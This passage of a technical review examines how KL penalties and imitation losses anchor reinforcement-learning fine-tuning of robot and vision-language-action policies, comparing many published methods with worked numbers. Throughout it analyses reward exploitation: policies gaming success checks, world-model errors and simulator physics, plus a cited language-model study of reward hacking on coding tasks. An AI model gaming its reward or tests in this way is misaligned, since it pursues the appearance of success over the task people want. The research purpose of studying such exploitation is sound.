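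Even with this freedom, RL could only build on behavior that already worked occasionally. Without demonstrations, the model's success rate was zero on all five tasks tested, including the can task, and RL did not raise it. The first successful pushes may have been clumsy grasps that happened to slide the can into place.

### Improvement or exploit?

One could call pushcut an improvement because the instruction specifies only where the can should end up. Pushing avoids the risk of a slipped grasp, and the demonstrations may have used grasping only because whoever produced them settled on one method. After RL, success on the can task rose from 28% to 61%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from pushing, because the success rates count pushes and grasps together. On the left and right placement tasks, where pushing also appeared, success rose by only 8 or 9 percentage points.

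Calling the push an exploit assumes constraints that nobody wrote down. A push might spill an open can of soup, tip over a wine glass, scratch the table or knock aside something in the way. People who lift the can avoid most of these problems without thinking to mention them. The success test covers only the result, so these constraints may appear only in the demonstrations.

Pushing may also depend on the simulator's physics. A simulated can might slide smoothly where a real one would catch and fall over. The researchers tested policies on real robots, but on other tasks, such as stacking bowls and ringing a bell, so those tests don't show whether pushing would work on a real table.

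Whether a push counts as reward exploitation depends on the purpose of the task. The same arm movement is probably an improvement when it pushes a sealed tin and probably an exploit when it pushes a full glass.

The KL divergence from the base policy doesn't measure harm, so it can't be used to distinguish pushing a tin from pushing a glass. Suppose the base policy pushes the object in one of every 10,000 attempts. Raising that to 90% adds at least 8 nats of trajectory KL for either object. At β = 0.2, the penalty would be 1.6, more than the reward of 1 for a success, so training would reject both behaviors.

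Improving the grasp would move the policy much less far from the base policy than switching to another method. Raising success from 28% to 61% takes a KL divergence of as little as 0.24 nats if the policy keeps its usual method. A KL penalty therefore favours refining the demonstrated method over replacing it. This is a sensible default if the demonstrators had good reasons for grasping, but an unnecessary restriction if they grasped only out of habit. An imitation loss has the same bias, since it penalises any action that differs from the demonstrated grasp.

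Telling the two cases apart requires information about the task. An engineer could require the can to stay within ten degrees of upright throughout the episode, so that a push would earn the reward only if it kept the can upright. But someone has to think of the constraint first, which is also the main weakness of the check that Luo and colleagues propose for learned rewards.

### Practising inside a learned world model

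A simulator can also be a neural network called a world model, which learns from recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy can then practise on these predictions without moving a real robot, but it can also exploit any prediction error to earn reward. For example, if the model predicts a successful grasp whenever the gripper closes near an object, the policy can earn full reward for near misses.

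Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to limit this exploitation. VLAW (Guo et al.) adds fresh recordings of the robot. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding et al., 2025) compares short predictions with demonstrations. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) proposes a design that has not yet been tested in experiments.

| System | Length of imagined practice | Reward | How the policy stays near earlier behaviour | Stated reason for this choice |
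|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAW | Whole attempts, shown for up to 20 seconds | A fine-tuned VLM judges success | It imitates successful attempts by recent versions of itself | Stable training that scales to large models |
| VLA-RFT | One action chunk | Similarity to the demonstration's images | A small imitation loss | Stable training |
| VLA-Dreamer (proposed) | Short | Similarity to a picture of the goal | The design calls for closeness to the pretrained policy but specifies no penalty | Limiting prediction drift and exploitation of the model's errors |

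Guo and colleagues measured how optimistic a world model can be. They took 50 short clips in which a real robot touched or moved objects, 30 successes and 20 failures. They gave the world model the first image and recorded actions from each clip, and checked whether it predicted the same outcome.

After training on expert demonstrations, the model predicted success in 11 of the 20 failures, which makes sense because demonstrations rarely show what happens when a grasp misses. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts reduced that number to one, but the model then missed four of the 30 real successes instead of two.

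These error rates can produce a large gap between imagined and real success. Suppose the policy really succeeds in 20% of attempts, and each attempt depends on one such interaction. With the model trained on demonstrations, 63% of imagined attempts would succeed, and about 70% of those successes would be false. With the policy's own attempts in the training data, 21% of imagined attempts would succeed, and about 19% of those successes would be false.

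VLAW trains the policy to imitate the imagined attempts that a reward model judges successful. In the idealised example, with perfect imitation and an accurate judge, the first, less accurate world model would raise real success from 20% to 30% and move the policy 0.47 nats from its starting point. The second would raise success from 20% to 81% and move the policy 1.5 nats from the same starting point.

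The error rates were measured on clips that used recorded actions, not actions chosen because the model overrated them, so they don't show what would happen after a policy trained against the model for a long time. An optimised policy could do worse. The test included only 20 failures, so the improved model's true error rate could be as high as about 25%.

Staying near the base policy makes more sense with a world model than with a reward model that confuses two drawers, because a world model's predictions tend to get worse as the robot leaves the situations in its training recordings. But a world model trained only on expert recordings may mispredict the base policy's ordinary failures, even before RL has changed the policy. An anchor to the base policy would then keep the robot in situations the model predicts badly. The anchor is more useful if the base policy's own attempts are recorded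 before RL starts and included in the model's training data.

VLAW repeats this step as the policy changes. In each of two rounds, Guo and colleagues recorded 50 real attempts for each of five kinds of task, such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. They updated the world model on a mix of these recordings and its original training data so that it wouldn't overfit the new recordings. The updated model then generated 500 imagined attempts per task.

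On the real robot, VLAW raised success by 39.2 percentage points over the base policy. Guo and colleagues attribute an improvement of 11.6% to the imagined attempts, so most of the gain seems to have come from real practice. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, the policy did worse when they either removed the real successes from its training data or halved the number of imagined attempts. These results support using both kinds of data, but they don't measure how much exploitation the real data prevented.

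### Short predictions and demonstration targets

Shorter predictions leave less time for errors to build up. If each predicted second had a 5% chance of a serious mistake, a one-second prediction would go wrong 5% of the time and a 20-second one 64% of the time. But a single action chunk is usually too short to show whether the robot completed the task, so training on predictions that short requires a reward for partial progress.

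VLA-RFT gets this reward from the demonstrations. The policy takes a real image from a recording and proposes several action chunks. The world model predicts the images each chunk would produce, and the reward is higher when those images more closely match what the camera recorded next. The comparison uses both pixel values and a learned measure of visual similarity.

This reward itself anchors the policy to the demonstrations. It would discourage pushing the can even if pushing worked, because the images would not match those of a grasp. The policy may choose different joint movements, but it gets the most reward by producing the same visible result as the demonstrations, with the same timing. That leaves little room for unexpected exploits or improvements.

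The policy could still exploit the world model. If the gripper misses the can but the model predicts that the can rises with it, the predicted images match the demonstration and the reward is high. Comparing predictions with demonstrations doesn't catch this error because the prediction itself is wrong.

The tests of the world model are only limited evidence that it predicts grasps correctly, because a model can have a low average pixel error and still get the outcome of a grasp wrong. On recorded actions, its mean squared pixel error was 0.0039. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the object covers 1% of the image, getting all of the object's pixels wrong by 0.3 would contribute only 0.0009 to that average, less than a quarter of the measured error.

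Even so, VLA-RFT's policies outperformed supervised baselines after fewer than 400 RL steps when tested in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, so the gains were not confined to the world model. This suggests that exploitation did not dominate during such a short training run. It doesn't show how well the policies would work on a real robot, or whether the small imitation loss was responsible for the gains.

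VLA-Dreamer would predict the VLA vision encoder's compact description of the image instead of the pixels. The reward would be the negative squared distance between the predicted description and that of a goal picture. Mastouri Kashani and colleagues acknowledge that this distance might not shrink steadily as the robot makes progress, and suggest adding a success classifier if necessary. Their reasons for keeping practice short and the policy close to the pretrained one are plausible, but the design has no results yet to support them.

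### Physics simulators and real demonstrations

A physics simulator calculates contacts from equations, but its objects and motors are still approximations. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) model all objects as rigid and use simplified convex shapes to detect collisions. After tuning, the simulated hand stayed within about 2 cm of the real one when both followed the same commands. That is accurate enough for useful practice, but a policy could learn to rely on a contact that the real hand would miss by a centimetre.

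A policy can exploit a success reward if it can collect it repeatedly. For one version of a pick-and-place task, Shi and colleagues gave a reward of 0.2 for grasping the object and 1 for placing it in a bowl, and deducted 0.4 if it later left the bowl. If the simulator gave these rewards every time, the policy would gain a net 0.8 each time it removed the object, grasped it again and put it back. The deduction would then have to be at least 1.2 to eliminate that gain. The trained policy's high success on the real robot suggests that it did not learn to repeat this cycle.

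Shi and colleagues anchor simulated RL to real demonstrations in two stages. They first train a VLA on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. They then run RL in the simulator while minimising

L = L_RL + β L_SFT(real),

where L_SFT(real) is the imitation loss on the real demonstrations. Here β is the weight of the imitation loss, not the price of a nat. They tested the method with OpenVLA and with π0.5, a flow-based VLA. The table shows π0.5's success rates on a real arm.

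| Task | Real demonstrations only | Real and simulated demonstrations | With simulated RL and the real-data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| Pushing the named cube | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Opening a drawer | 0% | 10% | 65% |
| Closing a drawer | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| Average | 27% | 46% | 66% |

OpenVLA's average rose from 40% with mixed demonstrations to 64% with the full method. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and the drawer figures come from only 20 trials, so small differences mean little. But the increase from 10% to 65% on opening a drawer is too large to dismiss for that reason.

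To find out what the real data contributed, the researchers removed it from each stage of the pick-and-place training. They report that leaving out the real-data loss during RL "substantially reduces success" on the robot, which they attribute to drift toward the simulator. This comparison is the most relevant to anchoring because both policies had learned from real demonstrations before RL began.

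Without real data in either stage, success fell to 6%. That policy never trained on real images, so its result doesn't measure how much RL damaged a policy that had. A separate policy trained in simulation with many different table and background textures reached only 11%, so adding visual variety did not close the gap.

None of these comparisons isolates exploitation of the simulator's physics. A policy could fail on the real robot because the camera images look different, objects slide differently, or RL made it forget what it had learned from real data. Shi and colleagues say they added the loss to prevent forgetting and keep the policy suited to the real robot. Their results support using it for that purpose but don't show how often the policy had learned to exploit false contacts in the simulator.

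SimpleVLA-RL shows that RL in simulation can help a real robot without this anchor. Its policies were trained on simulated demonstrations, then with RL in simulation, and controlled real arms without any real-world training data. Average success over four tasks rose from 17.5% before RL to 38.5% afterwards. Unlike the policies of Shi and colleagues, these had no real-world training to forget.

The paper also reports simulation results for two of the four real-robot tasks. On stacking bowls, RL raised success from 41% to 76% in simulation and from 38% to 70% on the robot, so almost all the improvement carried over. On placing an empty cup, success rose from 77% to 94% in simulation but only from 2% to 10% on the robot. (The paper's text lists handing over a block instead of this task, but the results table lists the cup.) Most of the gap between simulation and the robot on the cup task existed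 before RL, so RL exploiting the simulator can't have caused that part.

Ren and colleagues' 2024 table-leg experiment gives clearer evidence that an anchor can stop a policy from relying on the simulator. Their Gaussian policy worked on the real robot only when training included an imitation term. Shi and colleagues later showed that VLAs can make large gains on real robots while training with an imitation loss. In their tests, RL improved on supervised training at every loss weight they tried.

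The real-data loss constrains the policy's actions on images like those in the real demonstrations, whereas a KL penalty on simulated behaviour constrains its actions in the simulator. With the real-data loss, the policy could therefore learn to exploit the simulator and still act like the demonstrator on the real robot, if the network responds differently to simulated and real images. But that separation would also stop useful skills from transferring to the real robot. The drawer results suggest that the network shared enough between simulated and real images for real performance to improve.

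The loss also has little effect in real situations that the demonstrations don't cover, so a habit learned in simulation could reappear there. If the real demonstrations showed only grasping, the loss would discourage the robot from pushing a can on a real table, whether the can was sealed or open and full of soup.

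## How much improvement does a tight anchor cost when the demonstrations are suboptimal?

A tight anchor can prevent almost none of the possible improvement or nearly all of it. The amount depends mainly on how often the base policy already does what a better policy would do, and this frequency varies greatly with the kind of fault in the demonstrations.

### Three faults in demonstrations

The simplest fault in demonstrations is inconsistent quality. Suppose several people demonstrate opening a drawer, and some hook the handle while others pinch it and often lose their grip. The cloned policy does both, so RL only has to make hooking more common.

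Demonstrators can also share a consistent bias. If they all reach slightly to the left of the handle, the robot grasps the centre only when random variation cancels the bias, so RL has to build on rare actions.

The worst case is when the demonstrations lack a useful strategy entirely. For example, a drawer might stick and open reliably only if the robot lifts the handle while pulling. If nobody demonstrated that movement, the base policy gives it almost no probability.

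The table applies the cap on outcomes that follows from the trajectory KL. The reward is 1 for the better behaviour and 0 for everything else. The base frequencies are illustrative.

| Fault | How often the base policy does the better thing | Least trajectory KL to reach 90% | β at which the tilt reaches 90% | Frequency at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent quality | 30% | 0.8 nats | 0.33 | 98% |
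| Steady bias | 1% | 3.8 nats | 0.15 | 60% |
| Missing strategy | One in ten billion | 20.4 nats | 0.04 | About one in 70 million |

With β = 0.2, the anchor hardly limits improvement when the demonstrations vary in quality. It prevents a large part of the improvement when the demonstrators share a bias, and all of it when the better strategy is missing from the demonstrations.

A bias is harder to correct when the demonstrations vary less. Suppose the gripper's final position is a single draw from a Gaussian, and the grasp works only if the gripper lands at least 10 mm to the right of the average. That happens in 16% of attempts if the standard deviation is 10 mm, in 0.6% if it is 4 mm, and in about three of ten million if it is 2 mm. A base policy cloned from careful demonstrators who share a bias can therefore be harder to improve than one cloned from sloppy demonstrators.

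Removing the anchor would not teach the robot a strategy missing from the base policy, because RL can't reinforce something the robot never tries. SimpleVLA-RL failed in this way when its starting model never succeeded. RL can still find a missing strategy if the robot more often tries a weaker version of it, such as a slight upward tug, that also earns some reward.

### A reference that improves with the policy

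Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, argue that poor demonstrations do harm in two ways. They bias what the policy learns early in RL, and the KL penalty then limits how far it can improve on the clone. For rewards that depend only on the state, the researchers prove that the average reward per step of the two policies differs by at most

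R √(2HD),

where R is the largest possible size of a reward, H is the number of steps in an episode and D is the average KL per decision.

This bound is of little use for long episodes. Two average rewards cannot differ by more than 2R, and the bound reaches that value once HD, the trajectory KL, reaches 2 nats. The measured effect of changing β is better evidence.

Gong and colleagues measured this on four simulated tasks. Halfcheetah and Hopper are running robots, Reach moves an arm to a target, and attitude control turns a fixed-wing drone to a commanded orientation. The last row of the table shows their method, IRPO, after its second round.

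| Policy | Halfcheetah (return) | Hopper (return) | Reach (return) | Attitude control (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone without RL | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 17% |
| RL with β = 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16% |
| RL with β = 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 22% |
| RL with β = 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36% |
| RL with β = 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38% |
| IRPO | 7,678 | 3,045 | −5.3 | 54% |

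On Reach, the policy with the tightest penalty gained almost none of the improvement that a looser one allowed. A penalty can also be too loose. On Hopper, the policy with the loosest penalty in the table ended slightly below the clone on average, and its results varied much more between runs. Loosening the anchor further also failed on attitude control, where success fell to 27% at β = 0.0001.

IRPO improves the reference instead of only loosening the penalty:

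1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Fine-tune it by RL with a KL penalty toward that clone.
3. Record the fine-tuned policy's attempts, and replace the worse demonstrations with better ones from these recordings.
4. Clone a new policy from the updated demonstrations. It becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next round.

Gong and colleagues compared IRPO with a fixed penalty, with one that weakens during training, and with one whose reference is a running average of the policy. IRPO's average advantage over the three ranged from 10% on Halfcheetah to 42% on attitude control. But the fixed penalty used β = 0.1 on Halfcheetah, Hopper and Reach, which was not always the best setting. A fixed penalty with β = 0.01 beat IRPO on Reach, and one with β = 0.001 came within 4% of IRPO on Halfcheetah. The evidence for changing the reference therefore comes mainly from Hopper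 and attitude control.

The attitude-control experiments also show how the best β changed as the demonstrations improved.

| Success at attitude control | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone used as the reference | 17% | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| RL with β = 0.1 | 22% | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| RL with β = 0.001 | 38% | 48% | 57% | 66% |
| RL without a penalty | 26% | 48% | 44% | 56% |

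In the first round, when the clone was poor, the policy reached 22% success with the tight β = 0.1 penalty and 38% with the looser one. From the second round on, β = 0.1 worked best because the reference was better, and by the fourth round it was 16 percentage points ahead of training without a penalty.

Better demonstrations helped even without a penalty, raising success from 26% to 56%. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence of the early-learning bias, though a stronger starting policy could explain it too. Either way, setting β to zero does not remove all the harm that poor demonstrations cause.

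An updated reference preserves mainly the qualities that the selection rule favors, so the policy can lose some unmeasured qualities that a fixed reference would have preserved. When Gong and colleagues kept the shorter recordings, success rose from 38% in the first round to 54% in the second, but the policy's motion became much less smooth. Its average roughness score rose from 11 to 41, with a large spread. When they kept the smoother recordings instead, the roughness score was 13, but success was only 42%.

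Updating the reference also removes the fixed cap on the probability of rare outcomes. In the earlier example, applying the tilt five times at β = 0.2 would in theory raise even the one-in-ten-billion strategy to a probability of 88%. It would do the same for an equally rare exploit that earned the same reward, if training ever sampled it.

Since 2024, researchers have applied similar schemes to larger robot models. RECAP, for instance, doubled π\*0.6's throughput on some tasks while updating its reference policy with data from the robot's own attempts.

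### When a tight anchor speeds learning

The later rounds of IRPO fit a theory in which a good reference reduces the practice a robot needs. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin et al., 2023) proves that, in RL with a KL penalty toward a cloned policy, the number of practice episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy can fall in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Twice as many demonstrations would roughly halve the practice. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and larger ones with a linear structure.

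The result assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The penalised objective shows why. Its optimum π\* must score at least as well as any other policy, including the demonstrator's policy πE, so

J(π\*) ≥ J(πE) − β KL(πE‖π0),

where J is the expected reward and π0 is the clone. More demonstrations bring the clone closer to the demonstrator, which shrinks the KL term. An engineer can then afford a larger β, and a strongly penalised problem needs less practice because the clone already supplies most of the answer.

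Suppose the KL divergence of the demonstrator from the clone is 0.1 nats over an episode, β is 0.2, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy that maximises the penalised objective then has an expected reward at most 0.02 below the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator succeeds in 98% of attempts, this policy succeeds in at least 96%, so a looser anchor could add at most four percentage points. With a demonstrator that succeeds in 60%, the guarantee is only 58%, and we can't tell from it whether the robot could reach 95%.

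The inequality also holds for any policy, not only the demonstrator's. When the demonstrations are inconsistent, we can apply it to a policy that reproduces only the good 30% of episodes. That policy's KL from the base is ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, so at β = 0.2 the anchor lowers the reward by at most 0.24, and by much less in the table's example. When the demonstrations lack a strategy, the KL is 23 nats and the inequality guarantees nothing useful. The theory is therefore consistent with Gong and colleagues' experiments, because the two concern anchors to references of different quality.

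### A navigation policy trained without a KL penalty

*Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai et al., 2026) set β to zero when fine-tuning NavDP, a diffusion policy that plans a robot's path from colour and depth images. At each step, the policy proposes 16 paths. The training system scores them on a map built from the depth image, rewarding progress and penalising collisions, and GRPO makes the better paths more likely.

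Fine-tuning raised success from 52.0% to 58.7% in simulated homes that the policy had not seen during RL. The researchers say that removing the KL penalty improved performance, probably because it let the policy adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in its original training. They cite their ablation as confirmation, but it measures the other restraints on training and includes no run with a KL penalty, so no figures support the claim.

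| Version | Success in unseen homes |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 52.0% |
| Last five of 16 decoder layers trained, with clipping | 58.7% |
| Only the last two decoder layers trained | 57.3% |
| Whole network trained | 52.0% |
| Last five decoder layers trained, without clipping | 55.3% |

Sheng and colleagues' preferred version freezes the image encoders and the first 11 decoder layers, so RL changes only about 7% of the parameters. Training the whole network instead eliminated the average gain and made results less consistent, increasing the error margin from 1.4 points to 6.6. PPO-style clipping also limits each update. The experiment therefore shows only that fine-tuning can work without a KL penalty when other restraints are in place.

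A penalty would not necessarily have prevented this improvement. Raising success from 52.0% to 58.7% requires only 0.009 nats of trajectory KL, although the actual changes in the robot's paths may have added far more. The most useful missing experiment is to train the whole network with and without a penalty, since the lack of restraint did the most damage when the whole network was trained.

The gains outside the simulated homes are less certain. On a real four-legged robot, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the base policy in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In simulated scenes filled with cylinders and cubes, success rose from 88.1% to 90.1%.

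### A constraint that fits its data badly

An anchor can also limit improvement more than its designer intended because it measures distance from the wrong thing. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studied methods that learn from stored data and then continue with live practice. It tested them on HalfCheetah, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts by a behavior-cloned policy.

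BEAR keeps the policy close to a learned model of the behaviour in its data. It started well after training on the stored data but then improved very slowly during online training. When Nair and colleagues weakened the constraint, performance dipped at the start of online training, much as it did with an ordinary actor-critic method.

The strict constraint slowed improvement, but the researchers attribute this only partly to its tightness. As new attempts were added to the data, the behaviour model fit the mixed data less and less accurately. A policy held close to an inaccurate model may be unable to adopt good actions that the robot has already tried.

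AWAC avoids the separate model by training the policy to imitate stored actions, weighting each by exp(A/λ), where A is the critic's estimate of that action's advantage and λ plays the role of β. A good new action can therefore influence the policy as soon as it enters the data, but the reference becomes all behaviour so far rather than the original base policy.

AWAC learned to rotate a pen in a simulated five-fingered hand after 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of practice. Most of the alternatives Nair and colleagues tested made little progress on the harder tasks of opening a door and moving an object. AWAC also improved on three real robots, one of which opened a drawer.

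Later methods, such as that of Rudner and colleagues, learn faster than AWAC, but the early result still matters for anchoring because it separates two causes of slow improvement. The penalty may be too strong, which lowering β addresses, or the reference model may describe the data inaccurately, in which case it has to be improved or dropped.

### How cloning can lose useful actions

Even when the demonstrator is good, the cloned policy can be a poor reference if it misses some of the demonstrator's actions. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as having coverage γ if it gives every action at least γ times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. With γ = 0.1, the robot may need ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to try a particular action.

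Suppose a demonstrator regrasps the handle in 10% of the situations where the first grip feels loose. Ten recordings of such situations have a 35% chance of containing no regrasp. In that case, a clone that copies the observed frequencies exactly gives regrasping a probability of zero.

Wagenmaker and colleagues construct problems in which, with too few demonstrations, at least half of all datasets produce a clone that lacks an action any policy would need to match the demonstrator. Running the clone more often doesn't help, because it never takes the missing action. Restricting fine-tuning to the clone's actions, or using a reverse KL penalty with any positive β, would prevent the fine-tuned policy from ever learning that action.

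Adding the same random noise in every situation lets the policy try actions the clone is missing, but it also disrupts actions the clone already gets right. In the researchers' worst-case example, noise weak enough to preserve the clone's performance very rarely produces the missing actions.

Their method adds variety only where the data are thin. With a finite list of A possible actions, it starts from the estimate

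(n_a + 1)/(n + A),

where n is the number of recordings in a situation and n_a is how many of them contain action a. If there are four possible actions, one that never appears in ten recordings gets a probability of 1/14, or 7%. After 1,000 recordings without it, the probability is only 0.1%. The final policy mixes a small share of this estimate with the ordinary clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps the clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and that no method with the same guarantee can achieve much better coverage.

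Robot actions are continuous, so the practical version estimates uncertainty in another way:

1. Draw many random samples of the demonstrations, with replacement, and train a predictor on each.
2. In each situation, measure how much the predictors disagree. They disagree more where there are fewer demonstrations.
3. Add random noise to the demonstrated actions, with a spread that matches the disagreement.
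4. Clone a diffusion policy from these altered actions.

The table compares this method with ordinary cloning and with equal noise everywhere. To improve each policy, the researchers ran it for 2,000 practice episodes per task and trained a critic on the results. The robot then sampled several actions from the policy at each step and executed the one the critic rated highest.

| Success rate | Ordinary cloning | Equal noise everywhere | Posterior Behavioral Cloning |
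|---|---|---|---|
| 16 LIBERO tasks, before improvement | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| 16 LIBERO tasks, after | 36% | 48% | 63% |
| Lifting a cube, after | 68% | 76% | 81% |
| Can, after | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Square, after | 54% | 54% | 57% |

On LIBERO, the widened policy started with almost the same success rate as the ordinary clone but improved far more. The differences on Can and Square were small, so the benefit depends on the task. With DPPO, the widened policy needed about half as much practice as the ordinary clone to reach 75% success on Square. With noise steering, there was a similar reduction in practice on Can and on lifting a cube.

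Choosing the best of N sampled actions is itself a kind of anchor, since it can make no action more than N times as likely as under the base policy. This makes it especially valuable for the base policy to cover good actions. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' lifting task, the widened policy helped by providing better actions to choose from, not by making practice more varied. Success reached 83% when they collected practice data with the ordinary clone and sampled the final actions from the widened policy, but only 29% when they swapped the two policies.

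The result also appeared on a real arm, with ten demonstrations and 100 practice episodes per task. Success at putting corn in a pot rose from 3 to 5 of 20 trials with ordinary cloning, and from 7 to 13 with the widened policy. On a banana-lifting task that was not in the demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 10 with ordinary cloning and from 4 to 16 with the widened policy.

Widening the base policy also weakens a KL anchor's constraint on harmful actions. If widening raises the base frequency of an exploit from one in a million to 1%, the minimum trajectory KL needed for the exploit to happen half the time falls from 6.2 nats to 1.6. Noise based on missing data can raise the probability of actions that nobody should take as well as actions that the demonstrator would have taken.

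### Narrowing the base policy's behaviour

Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, argue that RL should instead narrow the policy's behaviour around actions that succeed. Their method, DICE-RL, assumes that the base policy already covers workable solutions. It freezes a diffusion or flow policy and learns a correction to each action chunk. The correction network also takes the starting noise as input, so it can correct each of the base policy's proposals differently. During practice, the robot compares several corrected proposals and executes the one with the highest estimated value.

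The anchor is a penalty on the squared size of the correction. DICE-RL drops the penalty on a correction if the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and that rating is safely below a return estimated from recorded experience. The second condition is meant to stop the policy from drifting towards actions that the critic overrates.

This penalty discourages precision less than a KL penalty does. For a Gaussian base policy, halving the standard deviation adds 0.32 nats per action dimension to the KL divergence, whether the original standard deviation is 2 mm or 0.2 mm. The correction needed to halve it has an average squared size of 1 mm² when the original is 2 mm, but only 0.01 mm² when it is 0.2 mm. A penalty in action units therefore lets a policy that is already fairly precise become more precise with little added penalty.

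On Tool Hang, a long simulated task that requires precise insertion, DICE-RL started from 50 demonstrations and raised success from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 episodes. Sun and Song also report reliable results on the real tasks of inserting a gear, screwing in a light bulb and threading a belt around two pulleys. In simulation, the actions became less varied mainly around moments such as insertion, where the estimated value also rose most, and stayed comparatively varied during movement through free space.

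Sun and Song also tested tightness directly by varying the weight of the penalty. A weight of 50 worked best on Can and Square, where 100 or 150 reduced performance. The three weights gave similar results on Transport. On Tool Hang, 100 worked best, so a difficult task does not necessarily need a looser anchor. Sun and Song suggest that the shorter tasks needed larger corrections, while Tool Hang needed small, precise ones and was easier to destabilise.

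Sun and Song's comparison of demonstration sets suggests that more coverage is not always better. On Transport, a base policy cloned from people of mixed skill proposed good actions more often than one cloned from skilled people alone and started with a higher success rate, but it ended up worse after RL. Its poor actions were also more varied, and Sun and Song argue that a small correction network learns more easily when the same few failures recur.

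But they agree with Wagenmaker and colleagues about excessive cloning. When they fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, the longest-trained ones proposed good actions less often, and intermediate checkpoints performed best after RL.

### When to widen and when to narrow

A policy can be widened and then narrowed, because Posterior Behavioral Cloning changes it before RL and DICE-RL changes it afterwards. Widening makes sense when there are few demonstrations and the base policy may have missed something the demonstrator does. Narrowing makes sense when test runs already include good attempts and the main problem is that they are too rare or imprecise, which is usually the case with inconsistent demonstrations.

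Neither approach fully corrects a consistent bias in the demonstrations. If 1,000 demonstrations all reach to the left of the handle, the predictors in Posterior Behavioral Cloning will give similar outputs, and the method will add almost no variety. It is designed to cover the demonstrator's actions, not better ones that the demonstrator never takes. A learned correction can fix the bias if the required shift is small, and a limit on the correction in millimetres then restricts improvement less than a KL penalty for departing from a confident base policy.

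A strategy missing from the demonstrations usually calls for new data. If five of every hundred demonstrations showed the robot lifting the handle while pulling, and the clone reproduced that share, the minimum trajectory KL needed to reach 90% would fall from 20.4 nats to 2.4. The tilt at β = 0.2 would then raise the strategy's share to 89% without loosening the anchor.

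## Can the anchor be loosened where it hurts and kept where it protects?

An engineer can make a tight anchor less restrictive by recording new demonstrations. Another option is to keep the base policy and change the anchor itself, by weakening it over time, moving its reference, applying it only where the reward is doubtful, or measuring distance differently. The aim is to prevent reward hacking without also blocking useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on coding problems and found that a KL penalty cut reward hacking from about half of the answers to none, but "largely by preventing useful policy change". Accuracy stayed within three points of the starting model's.

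### Weakening the anchor over time

The simplest schedule starts with a strong imitation loss and lets it fade. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used one to train a simulated hand with 24 joints to move a ball, turn a pen, open a latched door and hammer in a nail. Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), clones a policy from 25 demonstrations per task, then adds an imitation term to RL. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) gives the update as

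g = Σ_π ∇log π(a|s) A(s,a) + Σ_D ∇log π(a|s) w(s,a),

where the first sum runs over the robot's own actions, the second runs over the demonstrations, and A is the advantage. The weight w decays to zero during training. If it fell by 5% after each update, for example, half of it would be gone after 14 updates and more than 99% after 100.

The demonstrations cut the practice needed to the equivalent of a few hours on a robot. The hand also moved more naturally and handled variations in the task better. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that these policies outperformed the demonstrations while keeping their style, and that DAPG also sped up learning on real hardware. So a policy can keep a demonstrated style after the anchor fades, at least when changing it would earn little extra reward.

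A fading anchor can prevent early collapse, but it is weakest late in training, when the risk of exploitation is greatest. In Luo and colleagues' warm-start runs, about half of the rise in wrong-object failures came after round 20, so an anchor that had faded by then would not have prevented it.

Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Watch and Match*, replaced the fixed timetable with a test of whether the policy still needs the anchor. Their method, ROT, maximises

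(1 − λ) E[Q(s, π(s))] − α λ E‖a_demo − π(s_demo)‖²,

where Q is the critic's value estimate and α is a constant. The weight λ is the share of recently visited situations in which the critic rates the cloned policy's action above the current policy's. If the clone's action scores higher in 80 of 100 situations, λ is 0.8. When that number drops to 10, λ drops to 0.1. The same λ applies everywhere, so the anchor then becomes weak even in the ten situations where the clone still does better.

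Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on a real robot arm, with one demonstration and an hour of practice for each of 14 tasks. It averaged 90% success, compared with 36% for the clone. In simulation, the automatic weight matched a carefully tuned linear schedule and sometimes beat it, with less variation between runs on the Meta-world tasks.

These experiments can't show whether ROT prevents exploitation, because its reward measures how closely the robot's observations match the demonstration. Even with the anchor off (λ = 0), the reward still favours the demonstrated behaviour. If a reward model gave too high a score for opening the wrong drawer, λ would fall as the policy learned to open it. Choosing actions by value has the same weakness.

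Newer robot methods use variants of both ideas. Wang and colleagues (2025) gradually raise the weight on RL but keep the imitation loss at full strength, so the anchor becomes relatively weaker without disappearing. DICE-RL (2026), which Sun and Song tested in simulation and on real robots, decides action by action, dropping the penalty only if the critic rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and that rating is safely below a return estimated from recorded experience. The second condition can detect a critic that overestimates the reward, but not a reward model that overrates a behaviour, because the recorded returns contain the same error.

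### Moving the reference

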